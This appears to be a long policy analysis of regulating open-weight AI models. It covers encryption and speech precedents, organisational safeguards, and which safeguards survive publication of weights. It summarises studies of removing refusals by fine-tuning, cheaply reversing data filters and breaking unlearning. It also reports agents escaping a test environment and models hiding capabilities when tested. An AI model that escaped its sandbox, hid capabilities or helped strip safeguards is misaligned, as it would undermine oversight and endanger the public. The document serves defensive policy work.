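### Published encryption code

In the early 1990s the US government controlled exports of strong encryption, which makes messages unreadable to outsiders, much as it controlled weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. The State Department refused permission for both, and he sued. He won in two courts, but the second withdrew its opinion so that it could rehear the case, and the dispute ended before the rehearing.

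In 2000 the government began letting people post encryption source code, the human-readable form of a program, without a licence if they told officials where to find it. Since 2021 they have had to give this notice only for non-standard encryption. They can post the compiled program, the form a computer runs, on the same terms if its source code is public.

The government was right to drop a licence requirement that could no longer keep the code from anyone. Asking for notice was also reasonable, because developers could easily give it while they still knew exactly what they were publishing. For AI, a government might ask for notice and test results some weeks before publication, while it could still act on them.

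American policy has treated published weights similarly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but excluded published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. A more sceptical analysis in Just Security notes that controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check users' identities, and would do little about domestic misuse.

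But encryption is a misleading precedent in two respects. It mostly protects people, and the government's main complaint was that it could no longer read some messages, whereas a model that is good at hacking helps attackers as well as defenders. A competent programmer could also recreate Bernstein's program from his paper, so suppressing one copy achieved little. Rebuilding a frontier model from a paper takes many millions of dollars' worth of computation. Far fewer organizations could produce such a model, so a government has a better chance of controlling it before release.

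### Whether weights are speech

A law that required a licence to publish weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require people to get permission before they speak. In Bernstein's case, the appeal judges compared source code to the equations mathematicians use to express ideas. Another appeal court agreed in 2000 that source code is protected. A third agreed in 2001, but still upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

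Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that these cases don't help publishers of weights. Programmers can learn from reading source code, but even experts can't read a model's billions of weights, which serve mainly as instructions to a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

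Others would extend First Amendment protection much further. An essay in Lawfare calls language models a form of "pure speech", which would make any restriction hard to defend. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Americans have a right to receive what models produce, and that a developer's choices of training data and guardrails are editorial decisions like a publisher's. If he is right, a law requiring developers to remove hacking material from training data could be challenged for closed models as well as open ones. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes the middle position that weights may have some protection, but safety laws can survive a First Amendment challenge.

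Rozenshtein's point about reading is persuasive but doesn't settle the matter. Nobody reads the compiled code of a video game either, and he accepts that the government couldn't ban the game, because people have a right to play it. He replies that most people use AI models through a company's servers and don't need the weights. That is a good answer only while those companies offer models as capable as the one the government has blocked and let people use them for the same lawful purposes.

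Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and would build speech protections into any licensing system regardless. American courts required such protections when states still censored films. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to uphold a ban, and prove there that the film was unprotected. A licensing office for weights could follow similar rules, with a deadline of perhaps 60 days. The office would have to prove that a model was too dangerous to publish, which is close to the default that supporters of open weights want and the reverse of what Özcan and colleagues propose.

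## The case for fitting safeguards to the organization

Two developers that release similar models in the same way can still need different safety measures because they are organized differently. A company with thousands of staff can have a safety department that doesn't answer to the people selling the model. In a firm of 40, everyone answers to the same founder, and if the law requires a safety department, the firm may just give one engineer a new job title. A legislator could instead set how safe a developer must be and let it decide how to organize the work.

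This argument comes from contingency theory, the view that the best way to organize depends on an organization's size, technology and surroundings. The researchers who developed it mostly studied manufacturers, so applying it to AI developers takes several steps of inference.

### Woodward and her successors

Early writers on management looked for rules that would suit any organization, such as how many people one manager should supervise. In the 1950s Joan Woodward, a British researcher, checked whether successful firms followed such rules. *Returning to the Frontier of Contingency Theory of Organizational and Institutional Designs* (Van de Ven, Ganco and Hinings, 2013) reports that she examined 100 British manufacturers, recording features such as their levels of management and use of written communication. These features varied widely, mainly because the firms used different production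 technologies. Some made single items or small batches, some mass-produced goods, and others ran a continuous process, as a refinery does.

According to MDWiki's *Joan Woodward*, process firms had the most levels of management, and mass-production supervisors had the most people under them. The most successful firms had matched their structure to their technology. In *From medieval history to smashing the medieval account of organizations*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (2010) summarizes this, crudely by his own account, as routine processes allowing central control and non-routine ones requiring decentralization. Part of the pattern has held up well. Collins and Hull (1986), in *Technology and Span of Control*, call the finding about supervisors widely replicated and use data from 95 New Jersey manufacturers to explain it.

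Burns and Stalker (1961), in *The Management of Innovation*, studied British firms trying to move from traditional products into fast-changing ones. They described two extremes. A mechanistic firm defines each job precisely, keeps the overall picture at the top and sends instructions down. In an organic firm, people redefine their jobs as problems come up, ask each other for advice regardless of rank, and let whoever knows most take the lead. The mechanistic form suits stable conditions and the organic form suits changing ones, though firms frequently use both. Burns and Stalker concluded that "there is no optimum type of management system".

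Both forms have weaknesses that matter for safety. In a mechanistic firm, people can lose interest in a problem once they have passed it on. A design engineer told Burns and Stalker that after designers handed a design to production, they saw its faults as an annoyance caused by a colleague who couldn't do his job, and no longer as design problems. In organic firms, managers were often anxious because nobody had told them exactly what their job was. A safety task that belonged to everybody in such a firm could easily go undone.

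Lawrence and Lorsch (1967), in *Organization and environment*, compared firms in the American chemical, food and packaging industries. They looked at how much a firm's departments differ from each other (differentiation) and how well they coordinate (integration). Firms in more uncertain markets needed more differentiation, which required more integration. Successful plastics firms had a lot of both, while successful container makers, in a steadier business, were less differentiated, according to Buteau's *Lessons from Paul R Lawrence and Jay W Lorsch*.

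The Australian scholar Lex Donaldson has focused on how organizations lose and regain fit, the match between their structure and their circumstances. A firm grows or changes its technology until its old structure no longer suits it, its performance suffers, and it reorganizes. Size matters a great deal because larger organizations tend to be more bureaucratic, with more specialists and written rules. A startup that grew from 40 people to 400 would probably need to handle safety differently even if its models stayed the same.

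### From factories to accidents

Perrow became better known for applying similar reasoning to disasters. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he sorted technologies by two variables. One is interactive complexity, or how much parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can see at the time. The other is tight coupling, meaning one failure leads quickly to the next, with little slack or time to step in.

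The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 involved both complexity and tight coupling. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave partly contradictory readings, and the operators couldn't work out in time what was happening inside the reactor. Perrow argued that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of organization. Staff need freedom to investigate a complex failure on the spot, but a tightly coupled plant needs central control and drilled responses, because there is no time to debate. He concluded that plants with both features will occasionally have accidents, however well people run them.

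AI agents seem to qualify as complex. Barkett and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents undergoing evaluation chained several exploits to escape their test environment, then compromised another company's systems. How tightly coupled a model is depends partly on how it is released, though this is an inference from Perrow's definitions, since he was writing about reactors and chemical plants. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, a form of slack that a developer loses once it publishes a model's weights.

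Gudela Grote, an organizational psychologist in Zurich, connects contingency theory with risk management. Organizations can try to minimize uncertainty through detailed plans and close monitoring, or equip staff to cope with surprises where they arise. Grote (2011) argues in *Risk management from an organizational psychology perspective* that minimizing uncertainty works only where there is little of it to begin with. Most organizations need some of each approach, in different units and at different levels.

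In *Safety management in different high-risk domains* (2011), Grote asks what high-risk industries can learn from each other's safety methods and where the limits lie. In her view, the answer depends on the kind of safety at stake, how an organization handles uncertainty, and the regulatory regime around it. A rule about wearing a helmet, which protects the worker who follows it, has little in common with a procedure for protecting the people who live next to a reactor. Most AI safeguards are of the second kind.

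Vincent and Amalberti (2016), in *Approaches to Safety*, build on Grote's work to distinguish three approaches to risk. Deep-sea fishing crews seek out risk and rely on individual skill. Firefighters can't avoid risk, so they train as teams to manage it. Airlines depend on standard procedures and avoid danger where they can, which is why European aircraft stopped flying when a volcano erupted in Iceland in 2010. The airlines' approach is by far the safest, but it works only where someone can refuse to operate in bad conditions.

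A developer can usually decline to release a model, so airline-style procedures should suit that decision even in an otherwise informal firm. They would suit research on new training methods less well, because nobody knows in advance which steps to standardize. A single organization can use both strict procedures and improvisation. Air force pilots follow strict rules in peacetime and improvise in war, though Vincent and Amalberti note that pilots find it hard to switch back. This suggests fitting safeguards to a developer's activities as well as to the developer, so that a startup could keep its research informal and still follow a fixed procedure before each release.

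Pilbeam and Karanikas, in *Safety Science*, cite research showing that successful workplace safety measures are usually tailored to one organization and are complicated to move elsewhere. Researchers don't understand well how even hospitals borrow safety practices from aviation, though people often hold this up as a model.

### Fixing the result

A means-based rule specifies what an organization must do, such as employ five safety researchers. A result-based rule sets an outcome, such as a limit on the sulphur leaving a chimney, and lets the factory choose between cleaner coal and a filter. If the best means vary between organizations, a means-based rule will give some developers a safeguard that doesn't work for them. A result-based rule avoids this without letting anyone be less safe. Applying management research to AI law is a fairly large extrapolation, because the early studies mostly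 measured commercial success rather than accidents.

It also depends on being able to measure the result. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions with a meter. Airlines fly often enough for their accident rates to be informative. Vincent and Amalberti quote 0.63 accidents per million departures in Western countries and 7.41 in African ones. After a million departures, a regulator would expect about seven accidents at the higher rate and fewer than one at the lower, so it could usually tell the two apart.

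Catastrophes caused by AI models should be too rare for a regulator to judge a model by its record. Under the invented limit used earlier, each release may add at most 0.1 successful attacks a year. If a model's true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no attacks in *T* years is about *e^(−rT)*. To be 95% confident that *r* is no higher than 0.1, a regulator would have to see no attacks for about 30 years (*e^(−3)* ≈ 0.05). Most models are obsolete within two years. A few years without an attack are therefore very weak evidence that a model meets the limit, although organizations tend to find them reassuring. Barkett and colleagues call this "false assurance from prior success" and list it among the causes of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

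Regulators have to rely on indirect measurements, such as tests of what a model can do or how often testers get past its filters. These are useful but unreliable. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, write that AI capabilities are rising faster than people's ability to measure and manage the risks. They want tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide what it can do. Until such tests exist, a rule based only on results could reward the developer that did the least to look for problems.

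Grote cites an analysis of the *Challenger* and *Columbia* disasters which found that NASA engineers couldn't prove with numbers that a flight was unsafe, and that managers could then easily claim it was safe. When nobody can measure a risk well, the side that doesn't have to prove its case prevails. This is another reason to block a release when its tests are inconclusive, at least for a model clearly ahead of what people can already download.

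Legislators can also require an intermediate result. Nobody can measure how many disasters a whistleblower channel prevents, but a regulator can check whether a researcher's objection reaches someone with the power to stop a release, and how many days that takes. The law can require this and let the developer choose the method, whether a hotline, an outside lawyer or a weekly meeting.

When even an intermediate result is hard to check, it is better to prescribe the means. Bengio and colleagues judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which is a good argument for requiring those methods. Regulators can also combine required results with suggested means. The European aviation regulator publishes an accepted way of meeting many of its rules, and an airline may propose another if it can show that it meets the rule equally well. For AI, this would give small developers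 a default when they have no better method of their own, which is probably most of the time.

### Seven safeguards in three organizations

Barkett and colleagues recommend several organizational safeguards for AI developers, including independent safety teams and outside evaluation. They concede that they understate the differences between companies and state programmes. Any account of how each safeguard would fare in a 40-person startup, a state lab and an incumbent is an inference from how such organizations usually work.

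| Safeguard | Condition it depends on | Startup of 40 | State lab | Incumbent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate safety team | somebody above it is free of pressure to release | no | often not | partly |
| Internal audit | written procedures, and auditors who didn't do the work | rarely | usually | yes |
| Board committee | members whom management can't replace | rarely | may have no board | depends on who controls the votes |
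| Whistleblower channel | staff can report safely to somebody able to act | colleagues can guess who reported | secrecy laws may forbid it | mostly |
| Weight security | money for constant defence, and few people with access | no | in defence labs more than universities | money yes, few people no |
| Incident reporting | somebody notices incidents and tells an outsider | notices few | may have no outsider to tell | yes |
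| Outside audit | independent experts with funding and access | access but little funding | funding but little access | both, but it pays the auditor |

Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to report outside the chain of command that is under pressure to release, and to be able to stop a release without that chain overruling them. A startup has nowhere outside that chain to put them, because the founder runs everything, and the next round of funding may depend on the launch. Separating two or three safety researchers from the people training the model would also risk the handover problem that the design engineer described. It seems better to keep them on the team and give a veto over release to one person the founder can't dismiss, such as a reviewer on a fixed contract.

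A state lab can fund a separate safety team, but if a ministry has set the deadline, a different ministry should hold the veto. An incumbent may have the opposite problem from a startup, because its safety staff can be so separate that their findings never reach the people who decide. Lawrence and Lorsch's work suggests that firms whose departments differ more from one another have to work harder to coordinate them. Barkett and colleagues propose that management answer every formal safety objection in writing, which would force managers and safety staff to talk with little extra work.

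An internal auditor compares what staff did with what the procedures say. A startup that changes its methods every month may have few useful procedures, and any employee who understands the work well enough to audit it would probably be checking some of their own. Automatic logs of training runs, test results and access to the weights are a reasonable substitute, provided staff can't edit them and an outsider regularly checks a sample. Internal audits suit incumbents and most state labs better, though government auditors may know more about budgets than about models. At both, staff may complete and record every required step without making anyone safer. An auditor can reduce this risk by picking a few release decisions and reconstructing who knew what at the time.

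Board committees are useful if their members can refuse the chief executive and keep their seats. Founders and investors often hold every seat on a startup's board, and both gain from an early release. One independent director with a right to see the raw test results would do more than a committee of those same founders and investors. If a state lab has no board, a panel from several ministries or a committee of the legislature could take its place. Large companies can have weak committees too. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so he could replace the members of a committee that objected to a release. The law could at least require the committee to tell the regulator whenever management overrules it.

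Whistleblowers are hard to keep anonymous in a small firm. If only three people saw a worrying test result and one of them reports it, the founder has only three suspects. Startups would do better with a reporting channel that a regulator runs for the whole industry, backed by legal protection for whistleblowers who are identified. They could also make dissent routine by asking every researcher who worked on the tests to sign the release decision or explain in writing why they won't. Staff at a state lab may commit a crime by describing their work to an outsider, so they need an inspector who has a security clearance and doesn't report to the officials above the lab. Anonymity is realistic at an incumbent, where the main obstacles to whistleblowing are confidentiality agreements and the fear of losing valuable shares.

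Being small is less of an excuse for neglecting weight security than for neglecting any other safeguard, because a thief gets the same model whoever lost it. But a startup can't protect its weights alone. Keeping one security specialist on duty around the clock takes about five full-time people (168 hours a week, divided by 40, plus holidays), which is an eighth of a 40-person staff. The startup probably rents its chips, so the cloud company could guard the weights under contract while the startup reduces the number of employees who can copy them. Incumbents can pay for guards but have many more employees and data centres to watch. State labs vary more than either, since a defence laboratory may already have isolated networks, while a university that trains a public model is used to letting people in. For all of them, the law can set a required result and have it tested by experts hired to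 try to steal the weights.

Filing an incident report takes little effort, but somebody has to notice the incident first, and a startup may have nobody monitoring how people use its model. The cloud company that hosts the model could monitor it instead. Small firms also have too few incidents to learn much from their own. Barkett and colleagues recommend copying American aviation's anonymous, no-fault reporting system. A shared system like this would help startups most, because a firm with one near miss a year could learn from a hundred others. Incumbents have enough incidents but some reason to define "incident" narrowly, so the law should list the events that count. If its government allowed it, a state lab could report the technical lesson to a shared system without the details of its project.

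The cost of outside audits, and ways of sharing it, matter most for startups. A state lab can afford audits, but few independent experts have the clearance to enter, and foreign governments may not believe a domestic auditor who does. An incumbent can meet every formal condition and still get a weak audit. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing's own employees, acting for the US aviation regulator, did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX, and how the regulator's managers overruled engineers who raised concerns. The regulator had come to rely on the company's expertise. Barkett and colleagues therefore want evaluators who are not funded by the developer and don't need its cooperation for access. That would be hard to arrange for a closed model without a law.

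Most of these substitutes move a task from the startup to a cloud company or a public body, or from the state lab to another part of the government. The startup saves money, but somebody else has to do the work. A law that lets small firms rely on shared testers and a shared hotline should therefore not take effect until both exist.

### Mixed evidence and easy excuses

Van de Ven and colleagues report that studies supported contingency theory in fairly simple and stable jobs and organizations, but gave it only limited support in complex and changing ones, which is where AI developers would need it. *Examining Organic and Mechanistic Structures* (Kessler, Nixon and Nord, 2017) found that studies had measured the two forms inconsistently, which makes their results hard to combine. A regulator would therefore have no sound basis for calculating how well a safeguard fitted each developer.

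The case for flexible safeguards requires much less than the full theory. It requires only that a safeguard fails when a condition it depends on is missing. For example, an anonymous channel is useless when everyone can guess who used it. The case holds even if a better fit doesn't always bring better performance.

According to Van de Ven and colleagues, the management scholar John Child found that the better-performing airlines and manufacturers kept a consistent internal structure, even where it suited their surroundings less well. The weaker ones had adopted a mixture of arrangements in response to different pressures. This objection is harder to answer, because a regulator who replaces safeguards one at a time could create the same kind of mixture. A startup might end up with an outside reviewer, a cloud company's guards, a public hotline and government testers, with no contact between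 them. Someone should therefore assess the safeguards together, perhaps with a yearly simulated emergency.

Different structures can also work equally well in the same circumstances, which researchers call equifinality. This supports uniform rules, even though it also seems to favour letting developers choose. If a separate safety team and a reviewer with a veto would both work in a company, the regulator might as well require whichever is easier to inspect. Equifinality is therefore a reason to allow a substitute only where the standard safeguard fails, rather than wherever a developer prefers one.

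Institutional theorists doubt that an organization's structure has much to do with its performance. They argue that organizations copy each other to look respectable to investors and officials. The twelve companies in METR's survey promise much the same things in their safety frameworks, perhaps because they face the same problems, or perhaps because each wanted a document like the others'. Donaldson, in *Resolving the Conflict Between Contingency and Institutional Theories of Organizational Design*, accepts that the two theories often recommend different designs. He suggests converting the benefits of each design into money and choosing the one with the higher total. This may be sensible for a firm deciding how to run itself, but it is a bad guide for public safety. Suppose a board committee set up for show would bring a startup $2 million in contracts from reassured customers, while a change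 to its access controls that customers would not notice would prevent $5 million of expected harm to strangers. The firm gains more from the committee, but a regulator should count the harm to strangers and ignore the contracts.

The most serious practical worry is that organizations can easily claim a safeguard doesn't suit them. ISHN's *Dispelling the myth that your worksite is unique* describes managers in ordinary manufacturing who thought they had nothing to learn from the most reliable organizations because they didn't fly airplanes or perform surgery. Startups could say the same about incumbents, and state labs about everyone else. Sometimes they would be right, and a regulator with a small staff might not be able to tell when.

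Evidence from dangerous trades suggests that such claims deserve limited weight. Vincent and Amalberti write that even hospital units that constantly improvise rely on "a bedrock of core procedures". They also report that the fatal accident rate in deep-sea fishing varies by a factor of four between French ship owners and by a factor of nine worldwide. These owners are in the same trade and have the same need to improvise, so the nature of the work can't fully explain the difference.

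The simplest protection against excuses is to make developers justify each exemption. A developer that wants to drop a standard safeguard would have to say which condition the safeguard depends on is missing, propose a substitute and let an outsider test it. A 40-person firm could write this justification for whistleblowing in a page or two. If it couldn't think of a substitute for weight security, it would have to meet the ordinary standard or train a less dangerous model.

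## Which safeguards still work when the weights are public

Many standard safeguards depend on the developer running the service through which people use its model, so an open-weight developer could easily justify dropping them. For example, a filter needs a server that requests pass through, and a ban needs accounts. Safeguards that act before release or change the weights themselves don't depend on such a service, but they have other problems. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists 16 unsolved ones.

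| Safeguard | Needs control of the service? | What remains once the weights are public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filters on requests and answers | yes | protection for users who leave them on |
| Identity checks | yes | whatever hosting sites and cloud companies check |
| Monitoring of use | yes | nothing for private copies |
| Account bans | yes | nothing for private copies |
| Repair or withdrawal | yes | a corrected version that users may ignore |
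| Training the model to refuse | no | refusals, until somebody fine-tunes them away |
| Filtering of training data | no | ignorance, until somebody teaches the model the missing material |
| Tamper-resistant training | no | a higher cost of modification |
| Capability testing | no | results for the modifications that testers tried |
| Documentation | no | an accurate description of the original, though not of altered copies |
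| Staged release | yes, until the last stage | the head start that defenders gained |
| Tracing of copies | no | a chance of identifying some altered copies |

Refusals come with every copy of a model, but they may do little even in unaltered copies. UK AISI tested the hacking abilities of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but this barely slowed the testers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with attacks without any resistance when UK AISI and its American counterpart tested it.

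### A framework for open release

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It adapts an earlier one that Concordia wrote with Shanghai AI Lab. Tse and colleagues identified the earlier procedures that assume a developer can restrict access, monitor use or take a model back, and proposed replacements.

Both frameworks sort models into three zones. A developer may release a green-zone model with ordinary precautions, needs extra safeguards for a yellow-zone model, and must hold back a red-zone model. Open weights change the yellow zone most. A closed developer can manage a yellow-zone model by checking who its customers are, restricting what they ask for and overseeing where they use it, but these controls stop working once the weights are public. An open-weight developer should therefore hold off on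 unrestricted downloads of a yellow-zone model and instead release it in stages, give it only to vetted researchers, or host it while deciding whether to publish. A model counts as green only if its risk is acceptable even after somebody removes its safeguards.

Developers are supposed to decide where a model belongs by considering four dimensions together:

- Deployment environment: where people use the model, for what, and under whose oversight.
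- Threat source: who or what could cause harm, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model itself.
- Enabling capability: the abilities that make a harmful act possible, especially any that attackers would otherwise lack.
- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance because DNA suppliers screen their orders.

The danger a release creates depends on environment, threat source and capability. A model crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds what society can absorb, which depends on society's resilience.

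Publishing a model's weights makes the environment and the threat source worse even if the model's capability stays the same. The model becomes available to everyone at once, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organizations with as much money and expertise as the developer. The stronger groups can also help the weaker ones by posting a version without safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore want lower triggers (the test scores at which stronger precautions begin) for open models.

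The framework doesn't specify how much lower the trigger should be. One reason to lower it is that attackers can make a published model more dangerous than the version the developer tested. If the developer tests a deliberately modified version, the score already includes much of that danger, and lowering the trigger by the full amount would count it twice. Some extra caution would still be justified, because the developer can't monitor how a published model is used or recall it.

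Resilience is also hard to apply when the weights are public. Tse and colleagues write that the same model could be above or below the threshold depending on the society that receives it, but public weights are available to every society. Large American banks may be able to withstand attacks that would shut down a small hospital elsewhere, so a cautious developer would have to consider the weakest likely targets.

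### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Filtering removes hazardous text from the training data so the model never learns it. In the most thorough public experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The strict filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of words such as "pathogen", which removed about 8% of the main training data. A less strict version sent some of these documents to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

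O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they couldn't compare the possible answers side by side. On unrelated subjects they did as well as the unfiltered model. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing kind of biology, the models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps. Several hundred steps or fewer are usually enough to undo a safeguard that a developer adds after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, so a business that adapts a filtered model is unlikely to undo the filter by accident.

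The protection looks weaker when measured by the cost of removing it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100 in computing. The attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the tokens each model was originally trained on. It needed about ten chip-hours, while the filtering took about 2,900 (80 chips for a day and a half).

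O'Brien and colleagues reply that suitable text may be harder to get than computing power. The dataset they used for the attack, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. This is a good reply regarding the first attacker, but anyone who succeeds can share the restored model, and later attackers then need neither the text nor the computing power to restore it.

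Filtering also fails when the user supplies the information. The filtered models answered well when given a passage that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues could prevent this with circuit breaking, which scrambles how a model processes harmful topics, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They also tried teaching models false biology, but this didn't help much and often raised the filtered models' scores.

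### Conflicting results and larger models

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it published in August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI filtered out hazardous biology data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not cut in this way. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would suggest.

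The two results may be compatible. Halving a dataset still leaves half of it for the model to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed a lot of harmless text to make sure they caught the hazardous text. Wallace and colleagues also compared two different models, which is weaker evidence than training the same model twice. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on details that developers seldom publish. Developers could therefore comply with a law that only required them to "filter hazardous data" by using an ineffective filter.

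The 2026 studies mostly support filtering, but they used small models:

| Study | Largest model | What it found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | filtering works, and is cheap to undo for anyone with the right text |
| Wallace and colleagues | about 120 billion | partial filtering had little visible effect |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | filtering costs larger models more of the unwanted ability |
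| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion, trained on proteins | the same trend, but fine-tuning restores the ability for about $80 |

The summary of Rathi and Radford (2026), *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, comes from Maiwald and colleagues. They also cite a study that found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

Maiwald and colleagues worked with models that read protein sequences instead of words, and removed viral proteins from the training data. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved 99% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in nonviral proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins. The researchers could be confident of a loss in only one family of viruses, the one that includes HIV, and found almost none in the family that includes influenza. A regulator who looked only at the average could approve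 a filter that had little effect on predictions for the most worrying pathogens.

Undoing the filter cost more for larger models. If the cost rose in proportion to size, it would be around $8,500 for a model like GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If it rose as fast as it did between 150 million and 3 billion parameters, it would be closer to $40,000. Both estimates are very rough, because they extrapolate from protein models to a language model about a hundred times larger. Either sum might deter a lone amateur, but a criminal group could pay it.

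O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data can keep a model from learning precise facts, which it would pick up from relatively few documents, but doesn't prevent general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Other researchers had filtered out toxic material and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke.

### Training that resists tampering

Developers can also try to train a model to resist later fine-tuning, but these methods have a poor record so far. Casper and colleagues write that the inventors of such methods often report resistance to thousands of harmful training examples, but that other researchers usually break them within several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge. Tse and colleagues cite an attack on leading "unlearning" methods, which try to erase knowledge after training.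 The attack needed as few as ten unrelated examples. A developer's own figure for tamper resistance is therefore weak evidence until somebody else has tried to break the method.

Intervening earlier looks more promising. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical text out of the training data and periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting it. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. The suppression did some harm to what the model was supposed to keep, but this trade-off improved with model size.

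If O'Brien and colleagues' models had the same protection, an attacker would need about 6 billion tokens, some 40 times as much text as the researchers' attack dataset. The computing would still cost only about $1,000. But that much useful text on a narrow weapons topic may not exist, and it's unclear how far an attacker could get by repeating a smaller amount.

Another approach confines the dangerous knowledge to one part of the network during training, so the developer can remove that part before publishing the weights. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run produces two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else. This would suit a company that wanted to publish weights and also serve vetted laboratories. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated this method only at small scale.

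### Testing the model that attackers would make

In testing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. Taking the attacker's role, they first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. They then trained one version for biology, with web access, and another for hacking.

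The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own tests, and below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version barely improved after training on 264 exercises. It failed every attack on a simulated network unless the testers gave it hints. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches, which had little to do with security.

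According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company used these results to assess whether attackers could bring the model up to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards. It also considered whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI published the weights after an internal advisory group concluded that the modified model did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well.

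Wallace and colleagues didn't give rival open models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could be. That error is on the cautious side, because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But they may also have underestimated the danger of gpt-oss itself, because they never tried adding back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data, and a real attacker might use methods they didn't think of.

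As Thinking Machines describes it, the fine-tuning test of its Inkling models covered only the removal of refusals, whereas OpenAI also trained its model to get better at the harmful tasks. The narrower test is probably enough for models well behind the best ones available for download.

Which safeguards still work depends heavily on the attacker testers have in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, wants developers to describe that attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time before they start testing, much as medical researchers register a trial before they run it. This would stop a developer from dismissing a worrying result by deciding afterward that only an implausibly rich attacker could have achieved it. Describing the attacker in advance matters most for open weights, since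 a closed developer that misjudges its attackers can tighten its safeguards later.

These tests have no standard version, and few developers publish any. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning, although people can also combine models, compress them or remove parts of them, and any of these changes can weaken safeguards. Testing every combination would cost too much. Regulators could start by requiring tests with OpenAI's two kinds of modification and a written description of the attacker. A small developer could get both from a shared testing body.

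### Staged release

Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks as part of a staged release in which only vetted security partners could use the features most useful for attacks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects.

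If none of those flaws had already been fixed, the software's maintainers would have had to repair 174 a day to finish in two weeks, and its users would then have had to install the updates. Defenders usually have more warning than this, because closed models reach a given level of ability first. UK AISI found in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. But Axios reports that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, though it trailed them at exploiting flaws. Where an open model has already caught up, the developer's own delay may be the only warning defenders get.

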